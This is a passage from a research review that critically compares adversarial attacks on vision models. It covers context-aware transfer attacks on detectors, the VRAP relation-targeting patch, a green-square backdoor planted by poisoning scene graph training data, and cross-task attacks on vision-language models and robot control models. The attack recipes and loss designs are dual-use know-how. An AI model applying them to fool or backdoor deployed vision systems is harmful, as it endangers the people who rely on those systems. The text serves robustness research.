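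| Model | mIoU, random patch | mIoU, own patch | mIoU, worst patch from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 89.82 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 86.29 |
| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 65.38 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 80.97 |

Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the damage stays local in convolutional networks but not in transformers. The scores alone don't establish this. BiSeNetV2, a convolutional network, lost slightly more than SegFormer, a transformer (38.5 points against 36.3). mIoU also doesn't measure where the errors are. If a model labels the pixels around a patch as a rare class, such as "train", that class's IoU can fall sharply even though every error is near the patch.

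Other comparisons of detectors don't isolate the effect of distance. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that its patches suppressed detections in 89.7% of cases for Faster R-CNN, 77.5% for YOLOv5 and 59.1% for the transformer YOLOS. The attack chooses the patch's position as well as its pattern, so these rates may include patches on or beside the objects they suppressed. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) placed stickers at random. DETR scored lower than YOLOv5 but higher than Faster R-CNN, even though the stickers drew DETR's attention away from the objects. Repeating Nakka and Salzmann's distance test on current transformers, with a real patch, would provide better evidence than any of these comparisons.

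### False labels that fit together

An attacker can also exploit co-occurrence by changing several objects' labels at once so that the false labels support each other. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) tried this with full-image perturbations in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. They tested transfer between detectors, not between tasks.

They first counted how often each pair of classes appeared together in a dataset, and recorded the usual distance between the objects and their usual sizes. To make a detector call a bird a table, the attack works as follows:

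1. Optimise noise that changes only the bird's label to "table", and test it on the target detector.
2. If that fails, choose another object in the image as a helper. Draw its false label at random, with labels that often appear alongside tables more likely. "Chair" is a common result.
3. Optimise new noise for both labels and test again.
4. Continue with up to five helpers. If the image has too few objects, make the detector see extra ones, with positions and sizes typical for their class.

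The attacker used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and saw only which objects the target detector reported. Cai and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the target detector reported the false label at roughly the right place. They also ran a control with random labels and positions for the helpers. The table gives success rates on Pascal VOC with a cap of 20 brightness levels.

| Target detector | No helpers | Random helpers | Consistent helpers |
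|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 24.0% | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| Libra R-CNN | 21.4% | 29.6% | 38.4% |
| FoveaBox | 34.4% | 46.2% | 51.6% |
| FreeAnchor | 41.8% | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| DETR | 14.4% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 37.6% | 52.6% | 58.4% |

Across both datasets, all three noise caps and all six targets, the average success rate was 22.0% without helpers, 31.0% with random helpers (the control) and 34.8% with consistent ones. About 70% of the gain therefore came from adding helpers of any kind. Some of that is probably due to extra attempts, since each new helper gave the attacker another try. Consistent labels added only 3.8 points over random ones, but they did better in 34 of 36 comparisons.

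A follow-up paper, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), removed the repeated attempts and made the target harder to fool. The target rejected any image in which it detected two classes that had never appeared together in the training data, such as a boat and a stop sign.

The attacker has one attempt, so the choice of labels matters more. Cai and colleagues measured in advance how often noise could make a surrogate model mistake each class for each other class. For every other object in the image, they listed the labels that co-occur with the target label and chose the one with the highest success rate. This doesn't guarantee a consistent scene, because it compares each chosen label with the target label but not with the other chosen labels.

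On Pascal VOC, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a cap of 20 levels, the attack succeeded on 44.0% of images for RetinaNet, 51.4% for Libra R-CNN and 53.4% for FoveaBox. With random labels, the rates were 24.4%, 30.8% and 27.6%. But an attack with random labels can fool the detector and still fail the consistency check, so the gap between the two sets of rates doesn't measure transfer alone. The gap was widest on the surrogate (88.2% against 35.2%), where transfer plays no part.

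### From context within a model to transfer between tasks

For an attack through context to carry across tasks, the second model must do more than use context. The patch must be able to influence that model's output for the object, and the model must respond to the same pattern in the same harmful way.

The second condition often fails even within one task, as Aggarwal and colleagues found in tests on segmentation models. It also failed in Shekhar and colleagues' tests, where the patch made for SegFormer lowered that model's score by 36 points but lowered none of the other six models' scores by more than 0.2 points compared with random pixels.

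Co-occurrence looks more promising because it depends on the scenes in the training data, not on one model's weights. Cai and colleagues found that the co-occurrence tables for Pascal VOC and COCO had an average correlation of 0.90. A detector and a captioning model trained on everyday photographs probably both learn that chairs stand near tables. However, false chairs can mislead the captioning model only if the noise makes it recognize chairs, which already requires the attack to transfer.

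An attacker could avoid this problem by using a real picture as the misleading context, since most models would recognise it. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, an optimised pattern in the corner of an image could make YOLOv2 miss some objects, but a control patch of out-of-context image content in the same corner lowered its mAP by only 0.1 points. The control patch was not chosen to suggest any particular false scene, so a better-chosen picture might do more.

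Transfer between tasks is more plausible when their heads share a backbone, but it depends on where in the network the patch's influence spreads across the image. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, FCN used the same type of backbone as PSPNet and PSANet but was almost immune to patches 100 pixels away. That suggests the long-range influence in PSPNet and PSANet travelled mainly through components after the backbone, which a depth head attached to the same backbone would not share. A transformer backbone mixes distant positions before the heads separate, so a patch that corrupts a pedestrian's features there could affect every head. None of these experiments measured a second task on such a backbone.

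## Does attacking the relations between objects make a patch carry further?

Attacking relations could plausibly help, but VRAP, the one method built on this idea, provides little evidence that it does. VRAP trains a local patch to disrupt both the objects in a scene and the named relations between them. No experiment separates the effects of its relation loss and its object loss, and its scores suggest that most of the damage came from disrupting the objects.

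Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed VRAP in *Boosting Cross-Task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations*. They were concerned with systems such as Visual ChatGPT, which perform many visual tasks, including some that require reasoning about the scene. The caption "a man riding a horse" and the answer to "What is the man riding?" depend on the same relation. A patch that removes the evidence for that relation might therefore damage both outputs, even in models whose internals the attacker has never seen. Attacks on detectors, such as the one in Bao's (2024) *GLOW Global Layout Aware Attacks on Object Detection*, instead use co-occurrence and layout, which don't require named relations.

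### What a scene graph model predicts

VRAP gets its relations from a scene graph generator. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) defines a scene graph as a set of boxes, an object label for each box, and a set of relations between the objects. Each relation has a direction and a label, called a predicate, so "man riding horse" differs from "horse riding man". Researchers usually train and test these generators on Visual Genome, a dataset of about 108,000 annotated photographs. Its standard version has 150 object classes and 50 predicates.

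Zellers and colleagues' own model, MotifNet, works in three stages. If I is the image, B the boxes, O the object labels and R the relations, the probability it gives to a graph G is

Pr(G | I) = Pr(B | I) × Pr(O | B, I) × Pr(R | B, O, I)

The model first draws boxes around objects, then labels the objects, and then chooses a predicate, or "no relation", for each pair. Each stage depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake about an object also affects the relations predicted for it. In one example, the detector missed a house, so the model missed all five of the house's relations.

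The usual score is recall. R@20 is the share of annotated relations that appear among the model's 20 highest-ranked predictions. If annotators marked ten relations in an image and six are among the top 20, R@20 is 60%. Evaluators use recall because the annotations are incomplete, and precision would penalise a model for finding true relations that the annotators left out. A prediction counts only if both boxes overlap the true boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and all three labels are correct.

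Researchers test scene graph models in three settings, which differ in how much help the model gets:

| Setting | What the model receives | What it must predict | MotifNet, R@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate classification (PredCls) | Image, true boxes, true object labels | Relations | 58.5 |
| Scene graph classification (SGCls) | Image, true boxes | Object labels, relations | 32.9 |
| Scene graph detection (SGDet) | Image | Boxes, object labels, relations | 21.4 |

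Comparing these settings can show roughly where an attack does its damage. In PredCls, annotators supply the boxes and labels, so a patch can only disturb the visual evidence for the relations. In SGDet, a patch can also disrupt a relation by making the model miss or mislabel either of its objects.

### How VRAP trains its patch

VRAP follows the usual loop for training a patch, with a scene graph model as the surrogate:

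1. Take a Visual Genome image and paste an 80 × 80 pixel patch into it.
2. Run the scene graph model to get its object predictions and its relation scores.
3. Compute an object loss, which falls as the model recognises the objects less well.
4. Compute a relation loss by adding up the relation scores over all ordered pairs of objects.
5. Combine the two losses, and change the patch's pixels in the direction that lowers the total.

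If r_ij is the relation score from object i to object j, the total is

L = L_object + λ Σ r_ij, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

with λ = 0.01. The pairs are ordered because relations have a direction, so three objects give six pairs and ten objects give 90.

Ma and colleagues trained their patch on 5,000 images for at most two passes, or up to 10,000 image presentations. Pintor and colleagues used 100,000 presentations for their classification patches. A patch of 80 × 80 pixels would cover 1.8% of a 592 × 592 pixel input, the size that MotifNet uses.

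### How much the relations count in the loss

Suppose a photograph contains a man, a horse and a hat, and each contributes 0.9 to the object loss, for a total of 2.7. If the six relation scores average 0.5, they add up to 3.0. Multiplying by the weight of 0.01 reduces this to 0.03, about 1% of the total loss of 2.73.

The relations count for more in crowded scenes because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of objects. Thirty objects form 870 ordered pairs. If the average scores stayed the same and the object loss grew in proportion to the number of objects, the relations would add 4.35 to the loss and the objects 27, raising the relations' share to about 14%. The true share is probably lower, since most pairs in a crowded photograph have no relation and should get low scores.

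However, how strongly a loss shapes the patch depends on how fast it changes when a pixel changes, not on its size, because the attacker follows the gradient. If a small change to one pixel lowers the object loss by 0.002 and the sum of relation scores by 0.4, the weighted relation loss falls by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, twice as much as the object loss. A weight of 0.01 therefore doesn't prove that the relation loss did nothing, though it is a reason to check. Comparing the lengths of the two gradients during training would partly answer this.

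Even when the relation loss has a large gradient, it might attack the objects rather than the relation between them. Scene graph models compute relation scores partly from the features of the two objects, so a patch can lower the score for "man riding horse" by making the horse hard to recognise. The relation loss and the object loss can then push the patch towards the same solution.

### Results on scene graphs and captions

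Ma and colleagues compared VRAP with dispersion reduction, Lu and colleagues' method of flattening a network's features. For captioning they used OFA, a model that also handles several other tasks. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with captions written by people. CIDEr is similar but gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the captions of other images. A lower score on either measure means a stronger attack.

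| Task and score | No patch | Dispersion reduction | VRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredCls, R@20 | 59.64 | 59.42 | 59.30 |
| SGDet, R@20 | 25.40 | 23.75 | 21.96 |
| Captioning, BLEU-4 | 42.60 | 40.22 | 39.94 |
| Captioning, CIDEr | 146.49 | 138.16 | 138.62 |

VRAP's clearest advantage is on SGDet, where it lowered recall by 3.44 points, compared with 1.65 for dispersion reduction. But VRAP trained on scene graph generation, so this result is weak evidence about transfer to other tasks.

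Captioning is the better test, and the two attacks were almost equally strong there. VRAP lowered BLEU-4 by 2.66 points and dispersion reduction lowered it by 2.38, but dispersion reduction lowered CIDEr slightly more (8.33 points against 7.87). If disrupting relations were especially harmful to captions, VRAP, which targets relations, should have had a larger lead on BLEU-4 and shouldn't have done worse on CIDEr. Retraining both patches from new random pixels might well change which one does more damage.

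Both attacks left the captions largely intact by these measures. VRAP lowered the BLEU-4 score by about 6% and the CIDEr score by about 5%. These averages don't support a claim that the patch generally defeats captioning, though a few captions could still have become badly wrong.

Ma and colleagues conclude that VRAP transfers much better than earlier methods across a range of visual reasoning tasks. They name visual question answering as one of those tasks but give no score for it, and they didn't test the patch on ordinary classification, detection or segmentation. The published numbers therefore measure transfer from scene graph generation to only one other task, captioning, on one model.

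The comparison also lacks a harmless patch of the same size, so some of the loss on every row could come from the patch covering part of the scene. If both attacks covered the same area, occlusion can't explain all of VRAP's effect on SGDet, because dispersion reduction removed only 1.65 points in total, including any loss from occlusion. On captioning, the same reasoning rules out occlusion for at most 0.28 BLEU-4 points of VRAP's effect.

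Models' judgements about relations may be especially sensitive to harmless changes, so the control matters more here than in many other tests. *When Relations Break* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make many more mistakes about relations when someone adds plain noise to the image or rotates it. Neither change is optimised against a model.

Ma and colleagues also did not train a patch with the object loss alone, so VRAP's advantage over dispersion reduction on SGDet could have a simpler explanation. VRAP attacks the model's object predictions directly, while dispersion reduction only flattens its features. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a vehicle texture, a loss on the detectors' outputs mattered more than a loss that flattened their features. An object loss with no relation term might therefore beat dispersion reduction on scene graphs too.

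### Did the damage come through the objects?

VRAP lowered recall by 0.6% of its original value on PredCls, where the model is given the objects' labels and locations, and by 13.5% on SGDet, where it has to find the objects itself. One would expect this difference if the patch mainly disrupted object detection.

By a rough calculation, losing 7% of the objects would account for VRAP's whole drop in recall on SGDet, without any change in how the model judges relations. Each relation needs two objects, so if the patch makes the model lose a share p of the objects, independently of one another, (1 − p)² of the relations survive. VRAP left 21.96 / 25.40 = 0.865 of the original recall, which corresponds to p = 0.07.

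PredCls may be a poor test of damage to relations, because models can often guess the relation from the object labels. Zellers and colleagues found that when two objects in Visual Genome are related, the most common relation for their labels is correct 70% of the time. The correct relation is among the five most common 97% of the time.

MotifNet has this kind of guessing built in. Its score for each predicate is the sum of a term from the image and its context and a fixed term for the two object labels. Suppose the label term for "man" and "horse" gives 2 points to "riding", 1 to "near" and 0 to "holding", and the image adds another point to "riding". The model converts the scores 3, 1 and 0 to probabilities, and "riding" gets 84%. If a patch erases the evidence from the image, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and "riding" falls to 67% but is still the model's answer. To change the answer, the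 patch would have to create strong false evidence for "near".

If the patch instead makes the horse look like a fence, the model uses the label term for "man" and "fence", which probably favours "near". Even if the model still answers "riding", that answer counts as wrong because one of the objects has the wrong label. Attacking an object is therefore an efficient way to make this model get a relation wrong.

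A baseline from Zellers and colleagues shows how much PredCls depends on the image. It is a lookup table that ignores the image and picks the most frequent relation for the two objects' labels if their boxes overlap. The table scored 53.6 on PredCls at R@20, compared with 58.5 for the full model. An attack that made the image useless for judging relations, but did not mislead the model, might therefore lower the score by only about 5 points.

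VRAP's loss of 0.34 points is about 7% of that margin. The counter-argument explains part of the contrast between PredCls and SGDet, but on this estimate VRAP still removed only a small part of what the image contributes. The estimate is rough because VRAP's scores start from a slightly different baseline (59.64), and because a patch could push a model's score below the lookup table's by creating false evidence.

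R@20 also barely reflects damage to the relations that matter most to the argument for VRAP. About half of the annotated relations in Visual Genome are geometric, such as "above" or "behind", and another 41% are possessive, such as "has" or "wearing". Activities such as "carrying" and "eating" make up only 8.7%, so a patch could make a model miss many of them and hardly change the overall recall. Mean recall (mR@K) avoids this by averaging recall over predicates, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

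### The same pattern without an attack on relations

Ordinary image damage, such as blur, fog or noise, is a useful comparison because it doesn't target relations. In *Robo-SGG*, Lv, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained several scene graph models on clean images only, then tested them on 20 kinds of damage using a benchmark from *HiKER-SGG* (2024). The table gives mR@50 on clean images and averaged over the 20 kinds of damage, with the share lost in brackets. MOTIFS is a version of Zellers and colleagues' model.

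| Model | PredCls | SGCls | SGDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIFS | 14.6 to 12.6 (14%) | 11.3 to 4.5 (60%) | 7.2 to 2.8 (61%) |
| VTransE | 14.7 to 12.1 (18%) | 12.6 to 4.6 (63%) | 7.7 to 2.9 (62%) |
| DPL | 25.5 to 24.5 (4%) | 17.7 to 7.2 (59%) | 12.8 to 4.8 (63%) |

All three models lost far less on PredCls than in the other settings, just as they would under VRAP. The contrast in VRAP's results therefore doesn't point to any particular kind of attack, because almost anything that degrades the image will hurt a scene graph model least when it is given the objects.

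The SGCls column helps explain why. In that setting the models received the true boxes but lost about as large a share of their score as in SGDet, so most of the damage probably came from wrong object labels, not missing boxes. If this also holds for patches, an attack that only changes labels could produce most of VRAP's effect on SGDet.

Lv and colleagues' results also suggest that damage to the image can affect relations more than VRAP did. Ordinary damage such as blur and fog reduced MOTIFS's mean recall on PredCls by 14%, while VRAP reduced recall by 0.6% in the same setting. These figures aren't directly comparable, because blur and fog affect every pair of objects while a small patch affects few, and mean recall is more sensitive to errors on rare predicates. Still, the 14% drop shows that PredCls scores depend partly on the image, at least when measured by mean recall.

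VRAP's patch cut SGDet R@20 by 3.44 points on the model it was tested on. Ordinary image damage cut the same score by 17.7 points, from 23.5 to 5.8, on EGTR, a model that predicts objects and relations together.

The reply about guessing also weakens the original case for attacking relations. If a model infers "riding" mainly from "man" and "horse", a patch has little separate evidence about the relation to destroy. Captioning models may infer relations in a similar way, since they learn from many sentences in which men ride horses. An attacker would then gain more by attacking the objects, and the relation loss would add little however heavily it was weighted.

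### Later attacks on scene graph models

No other group appears to have published a replication of VRAP. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) cites VRAP but instead studies whether an attack on a vision-language model still works when the user changes the prompt.

Researchers have since made scene graph models themselves the target. Zhao and colleagues (2024) choose false relations, such as "dog riding bicycle", and change the input image until the model outputs them. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor attack, in which an attacker who controls the model's training teaches it to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the image.

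Chang and colleagues used a plain green square of 32 × 32 pixels, near the bottom-left corner of the image, as their trigger. It is not an adversarial patch, because its pixels are not optimised and it would have no special effect on a model without the backdoor. They wanted the model to report that things were "in front of" a car whenever the square appeared, whatever their real relation to the car. They added the square to 530 training images, 0.7% of the training set, and changed the relevant predicates, but left all boxes and object labels unchanged.

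Training on these altered images wasn't enough. One model almost never reported the false relation, and two others reported it about as often without the square as with it. Chang and colleagues therefore added two losses. One pushes the false relation above the model's other guesses, so that it isn't dropped when they are ranked. The other rewards a high score for the false relation only when the square is present and the pair involves a car.

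The table shows the results with both losses. Net success is the share of car relations for which the false version appeared among the top 100 guesses, minus the same share on clean images. The last two columns give R@100 for relations in general.

| Model | Net success | Net success after the swap described below | Recall, clean images | Recall on relations without cars as their object, square present |
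|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, predicates partly unseen in training | 59.0 | 0 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| OvSGTR, all predicates seen in training | 43.3 | 0 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| RelationFormer | 43.8 | 1.0 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

This attack changed relations while leaving objects recognisable, which VRAP's scores don't establish for VRAP. A false relation counts as a success only if the model finds both objects and labels them correctly. With the square present, the first model reported the attacker's relation for 59% of the car pairs, though it found only about 18% of the other annotated relations. It must therefore still have recognised both objects in most of the attacked pairs.

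Chang and colleagues also traced how a square in the corner could affect a pair of objects elsewhere. The models choose a predicate using three sets of features, one for each of the two objects and one that summarises the whole scene. The researchers ran each model on an image with the square but replaced the scene summary with the one from the clean image. The swap removed all of the net success in both versions of OvSGTR and nearly all of it in RelationFormer. In the first OvSGTR model, 7.7% of the summary's attention fell on the square, compared with 0.17% in a clean model.

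But the scene summary isn't the only possible route. Chang and colleagues repeated the training with the square's influence on the summary blocked. The first OvSGTR model then barely learned the backdoor, but RelationFormer learned it about as well as before, evidently because its object features could carry the signal instead.

These results show that a small region can alter relations without disrupting object recognition, so VRAP's small effect on PredCls is not a general limit on what attacks can do to relations. But the attacker achieved this by changing the model's weights, which someone with only a printed patch can't do. Transfer across tasks faces another obstacle, because most of the effect came through the scene summary, a component of scene graph models that a separately trained captioning model doesn't have. An attack that works through this component would have to affect the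 captions another way.

If a captioning or question-answering system takes a scene graph as its input, however, a patch that creates false relations in the graph wouldn't need to fool that system directly. The false relations would pass into its captions and answers, just as a detector's misses passed into the trackers that Huang and colleagues tested.

### An experiment that could settle the question

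The evidence mainly lacks a comparison of patches that differ only in how they treat relations. The patches should have the same size, placement, training images and number of updates. Each version also needs several random starts, because VRAP's lead on captioning was so small.

| Patch | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Object loss alone (λ = 0) | How far VRAP gets without relations |
| Object loss and relation loss, with several values of λ | Whether relations add anything, and at what weight |
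| Relation loss, with a penalty for changing any box or object label | Whether damage to relations transfers by itself |
| Grey square | How much is due to occlusion |

The patch with the penalty matters most because, under VRAP's own loss, attacking objects can also lower the relation scores. On the surrogate, this patch should lower mean recall on PredCls and leave object detection unchanged. If no such patch exists at this size, that would suggest that test-time patches can't attack relations separately from objects.

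The targets should include models the attacker never used, in tasks that depend on relations to different degrees. Detection is a useful comparison because it doesn't require named relations. If a patch is stronger because it attacks relations, its advantage over the object-only patch should be larger in captioning and question answering than in detection.

Question answering allows the cleanest comparison, since a yes-or-no question can be about an object or a relation in the same kind of image. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses two existing sets of such questions for another purpose. The questions in POPE are about whether an object is present ("Is there a chair in the image?"), and those in R-Bench are about relations ("Is the man in the image wearing a black jacket?"). Before counting an error on a relation, the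 experimenter should check that the model still recognises both objects with the patch in place. Otherwise a failure to recognise the jacket would look like a failure to understand "wearing".

The choice of questions also affects how much damage the test can detect. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) reports scores for four unattacked vision-language models. They answered 78% to 80% of R-Bench questions about the whole image correctly, and 61% to 69% of those about particular objects. On real photographs from another relation benchmark, MMRel, they scored 50% to 53%. If half the correct answers are "yes", guessing scores 50%, so a patch could hardly lower the MMRel scores, while the whole-image scores could fall nearly 30 points before reaching chance.

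They also require a large sample. With accuracy near 78% and 5,000 separate questions for each patch, a difference of less than about 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Asking the same questions under every patch would make the comparison more sensitive, because each question would serve as its own control.

Ma and colleagues' explanation would have direct support if the patch trained with both losses caused more errors on relation questions than the object-only patch, on unseen models that still recognised the objects. If the two patches caused equally many errors, the attack would be on objects and the relation loss would be unnecessary.

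## Do attacks carry across tasks in vision-language models and robots?

Attacks carry across tasks more easily when the tasks share a network, or at least an image encoder. Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt, often perform many tasks with the same weights, so an attacker can disrupt a second task without fooling a second model. In robotics, "task" usually means a job, such as putting a bowl on a plate. A patch made using images of one job can stop a robot from doing dozens of others, but the model produces the same kind of output in all of them.

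### One network, many prompts

OFA, the model whose captions VRAP's patch damaged only slightly, can also detect objects and label regions. The prompt specifies the task, and OFA uses the same output head for every task, producing each answer as a sequence of tokens, including box coordinates. An attacker who alters an image can't know which prompt a user will choose, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

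An attack transfers across prompts if it fools the same model whatever the user asks. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested transfer across prompts and between models. They altered the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, to try to make three vision-language models (Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP) answer "unknown" to classification, captioning and question-answering prompts.

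Noise optimised for one prompt transferred poorly to others. Optimising for several prompts at once helped, but using more than ten added little. Luo and colleagues got better results by also altering the prompts' internal representations during optimisation to make the attack harder.

The attack rarely transferred to other models. It almost never worked between models of clearly different design, and it worked in only about 10% of cases between the closely related BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The answer had to match "unknown" exactly, and an attack that aimed for any wrong answer might transfer more often.

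### Changing one object in four outputs

Another kind of attack tries to change the identity of one object, for example from a cat to a dog, in everything the model reports. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a test set of 3,000 COCO photographs for this purpose. They defined success separately for four tasks:

| Task | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Captioning | The caption mentions a dog and no cat |
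| Detection | The model draws a box labelled "dog" around the cat |
| Region labelling | The model labels the cat's region "dog" |
| Localisation | The model, asked to find a dog, draws a box around the cat |

Their main score is the share of images on which the same noise succeeds at all four tasks. An average over tasks would be misleading, because an attack could fool captioning on half the images and detection on the other half without fooling both on any single image.

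They first optimised noise for one task at a time on Florence-2, a model that performs all four. They also tested their own method, CRAFT, which attacks the image features instead of any task's output. All the attacks perturbed the full image, with a cap of 16 levels. The table gives success rates.

| Noise optimised for | Captioning | Detection | Region labelling | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
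| Captioning | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region labelling | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| Object features (CRAFT) | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

An attack on one task may not transfer to another, even when both tasks share all their weights. Noise designed to attack captioning almost always changed the caption but changed the detector's label on only a quarter of the images. Noise designed to attack region labelling transferred best, probably because that task depends most directly on the object's identity.

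The successes also fell largely on the same images. Captioning noise fooled detection on 24.1% of images and all four tasks on 21.3%, so about 88% of the images that fooled detection also fooled the other three tasks. If the four successes were independent, they would coincide on only about 2% of images. Shared features would produce this overlap, but so would some images being easier to attack than others. Zhao and colleagues found that changes within a category, such as turning one animal into another, were generally easier.

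CRAFT moves the encoder's features for the object's region towards the model's representation of the word "dog" and away from those of other classes. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same loss to the features of the whole image, the success rate on all four tasks fell from 47.1% to 15.0%.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with two evolutionary searches. One keeps several candidate noise patterns, selects those that bring the object's features closest to "dog", and produces new candidates by mutating and mixing them. The other evolves a set of text representations close to "cat", and the noise must push the object's features away from all of them.

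The noise stays inside the object's box, but it isn't an adversarial patch. Each pixel can change by at most 32 levels, and the attacker computes new noise for every image. The noise also covers the object, which fills between 10% and 50% of the image in this test set. On Florence-2, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of images for captioning, 61.1% for detection, 84.6% for region labelling and 62.8% for localisation. It succeeded at all four tasks on 44.3% of images.

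Lin and colleagues report that their method beats CRAFT, which reached 35.5% in their comparison, but Zhao and colleagues had reported 47.1% for CRAFT with half the noise cap. Lin and colleagues' figures for the other four baselines, 6.7% to 26.4% on Florence-2, are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published for the lower cap. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that evolutionary search is better.

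A table in the supplement also overstates the lead over single-task noise. It lists the new method's rate for fooling at least three tasks, 62.3%, in the column for fooling all four. The correct figure is 44.3%, only slightly above the 42.0% for region-labelling noise, whose cap was half as large.

The tests of the method's individual parts are more informative. An ordinary gradient attack confined to the object's box succeeded on all four tasks for 31.1% of images. Evolving only the text representations raised this to 44.0%, and evolving only the noise raised it to 41.4%. Evolving both gave 44.3%, only about nine more images in 3,000 than evolving the text representations alone.

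Localisation was much easier to attack than the other tasks. With a cap of only 4 levels, Florence-2 drew a box around the wrong object on 63.6% of images, while attack success rates for the other three tasks stayed below 3%. A request to find a dog implies that there is one, so a slight disturbance may be enough to make the model choose the most prominent object. Neither study tested random noise, so it is unclear whether this failure requires an optimised attack.

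Lin and colleagues also give success rates on all four tasks for UnifiedIO-2 (51.0%) and OFA (22.4%), but their paper is unclear about what these rates measure. They describe the results as tests of transfer from Florence-2. If so, the noise fooled UnifiedIO-2 more often than it fooled Florence-2, the model used to make it, which would be unusual. If they optimised new noise for each model, the rates don't measure transfer.

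### CLIP and the models built from it

CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. Developers adapt it to other tasks by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The resulting models have different weights but a common origin, so they are an intermediate case between a single shared network and unrelated networks.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, attacked CLIP and DenseCLIP, a detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both used a ResNet-50 image encoder. The attacks were full-image perturbations capped at 8 levels. For CLIP, the table gives recall@1, the share of images for which the model ranks a correct caption first.

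| Noise made on | DenseCLIP, detection (mAP) | CLIP, retrieval (recall@1) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1% |
| Both, with the losses combined | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.2% |

The models' common origin did little to help the noise transfer. Noise that reduced the detector's score to zero lowered CLIP's recall by only 9%, while the detector lost about 15% of its mAP to noise made on CLIP. These figures point the opposite way from Liu and colleagues' claim that noise made for fine-grained tasks such as detection tends to transfer better. Both losses are small, and without a random-noise control, some of each could come from ordinary image damage.

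Combining the two losses hardly improved the attack on CLIP. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradient conflict, in which the detector's gradients dominate. They infer the dominance mainly from the outcome, but the outcome would be much the same if the detector's loss were on a larger scale. Giving CLIP's loss more weight would be a simple test.

They instead attacked the models one after the other, allowing 6 levels of change for the detector and then 2 for CLIP. Attacking CLIP first with the same split was less effective: retrieval lost only 14.5% of its recall, because the larger detector noise largely undid the earlier attack. The detector's loss when it was attacked first is less certain, since the paper gives 78.8% in one table and 89.8% in another for the same settings.

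The two-stage attack uses gradients from both models, so its success isn't evidence of transfer to an unseen model. The results also don't show what happens when several tasks use exactly the same frozen encoder, because DenseCLIP's weights differ from CLIP's.

### From one robot job to another

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs the robot's movements. A new job changes the scene and the instruction, but the model still outputs movements. An attack that transfers between jobs is therefore more like an ordinary patch that works on new images than one that transfers from classification to depth estimation.

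In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the harder problem of transfer to other robot models. Their patch covered about 5% of the camera image and was placed where it didn't hide the objects. They optimised it on a version of OpenVLA, an open robot model, and tested it on other models in LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with four sets of ten jobs. The table shows the share of attempts in which the robot completed the job.

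| Robot model tested | Relation to OpenVLA | No patch | Best earlier patch method | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Fine-tuned on all four sets together | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Fine-tuned separately on each set | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| π0 | Different design and training | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |

The patch was highly effective against one model closely related to OpenVLA but barely affected π0, whose job success fell by 6 points. Even that small drop may not come from the optimised pattern. In a separate test on OpenVLA, a patch of random noise lowered job success by nearly as much, from 76.5% to 71.7%. The transfer tests didn't include a random-noise patch for comparison.

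Lu, Yu and colleagues also report results for a "physical" setting, in which success fell to 40.25%, 61.50% and 83.50% on the same three models. They optimised this patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, but tested it in the simulator. In a small trial with a real robot, the patch made the robot fail three times at each of three jobs.

The patch works mainly by changing the surrogate's image features as much as possible. Lu, Yu and colleagues expected this to transfer because the features of different robot models are related. They found that a linear map from the surrogate's features explained about 65% of the variance in a target model's features (R² = 0.654). If Δz is the change in the surrogate's features and Δg the change in the target's, they show that

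size of Δg ≥ σ × (size of Δz) − ε

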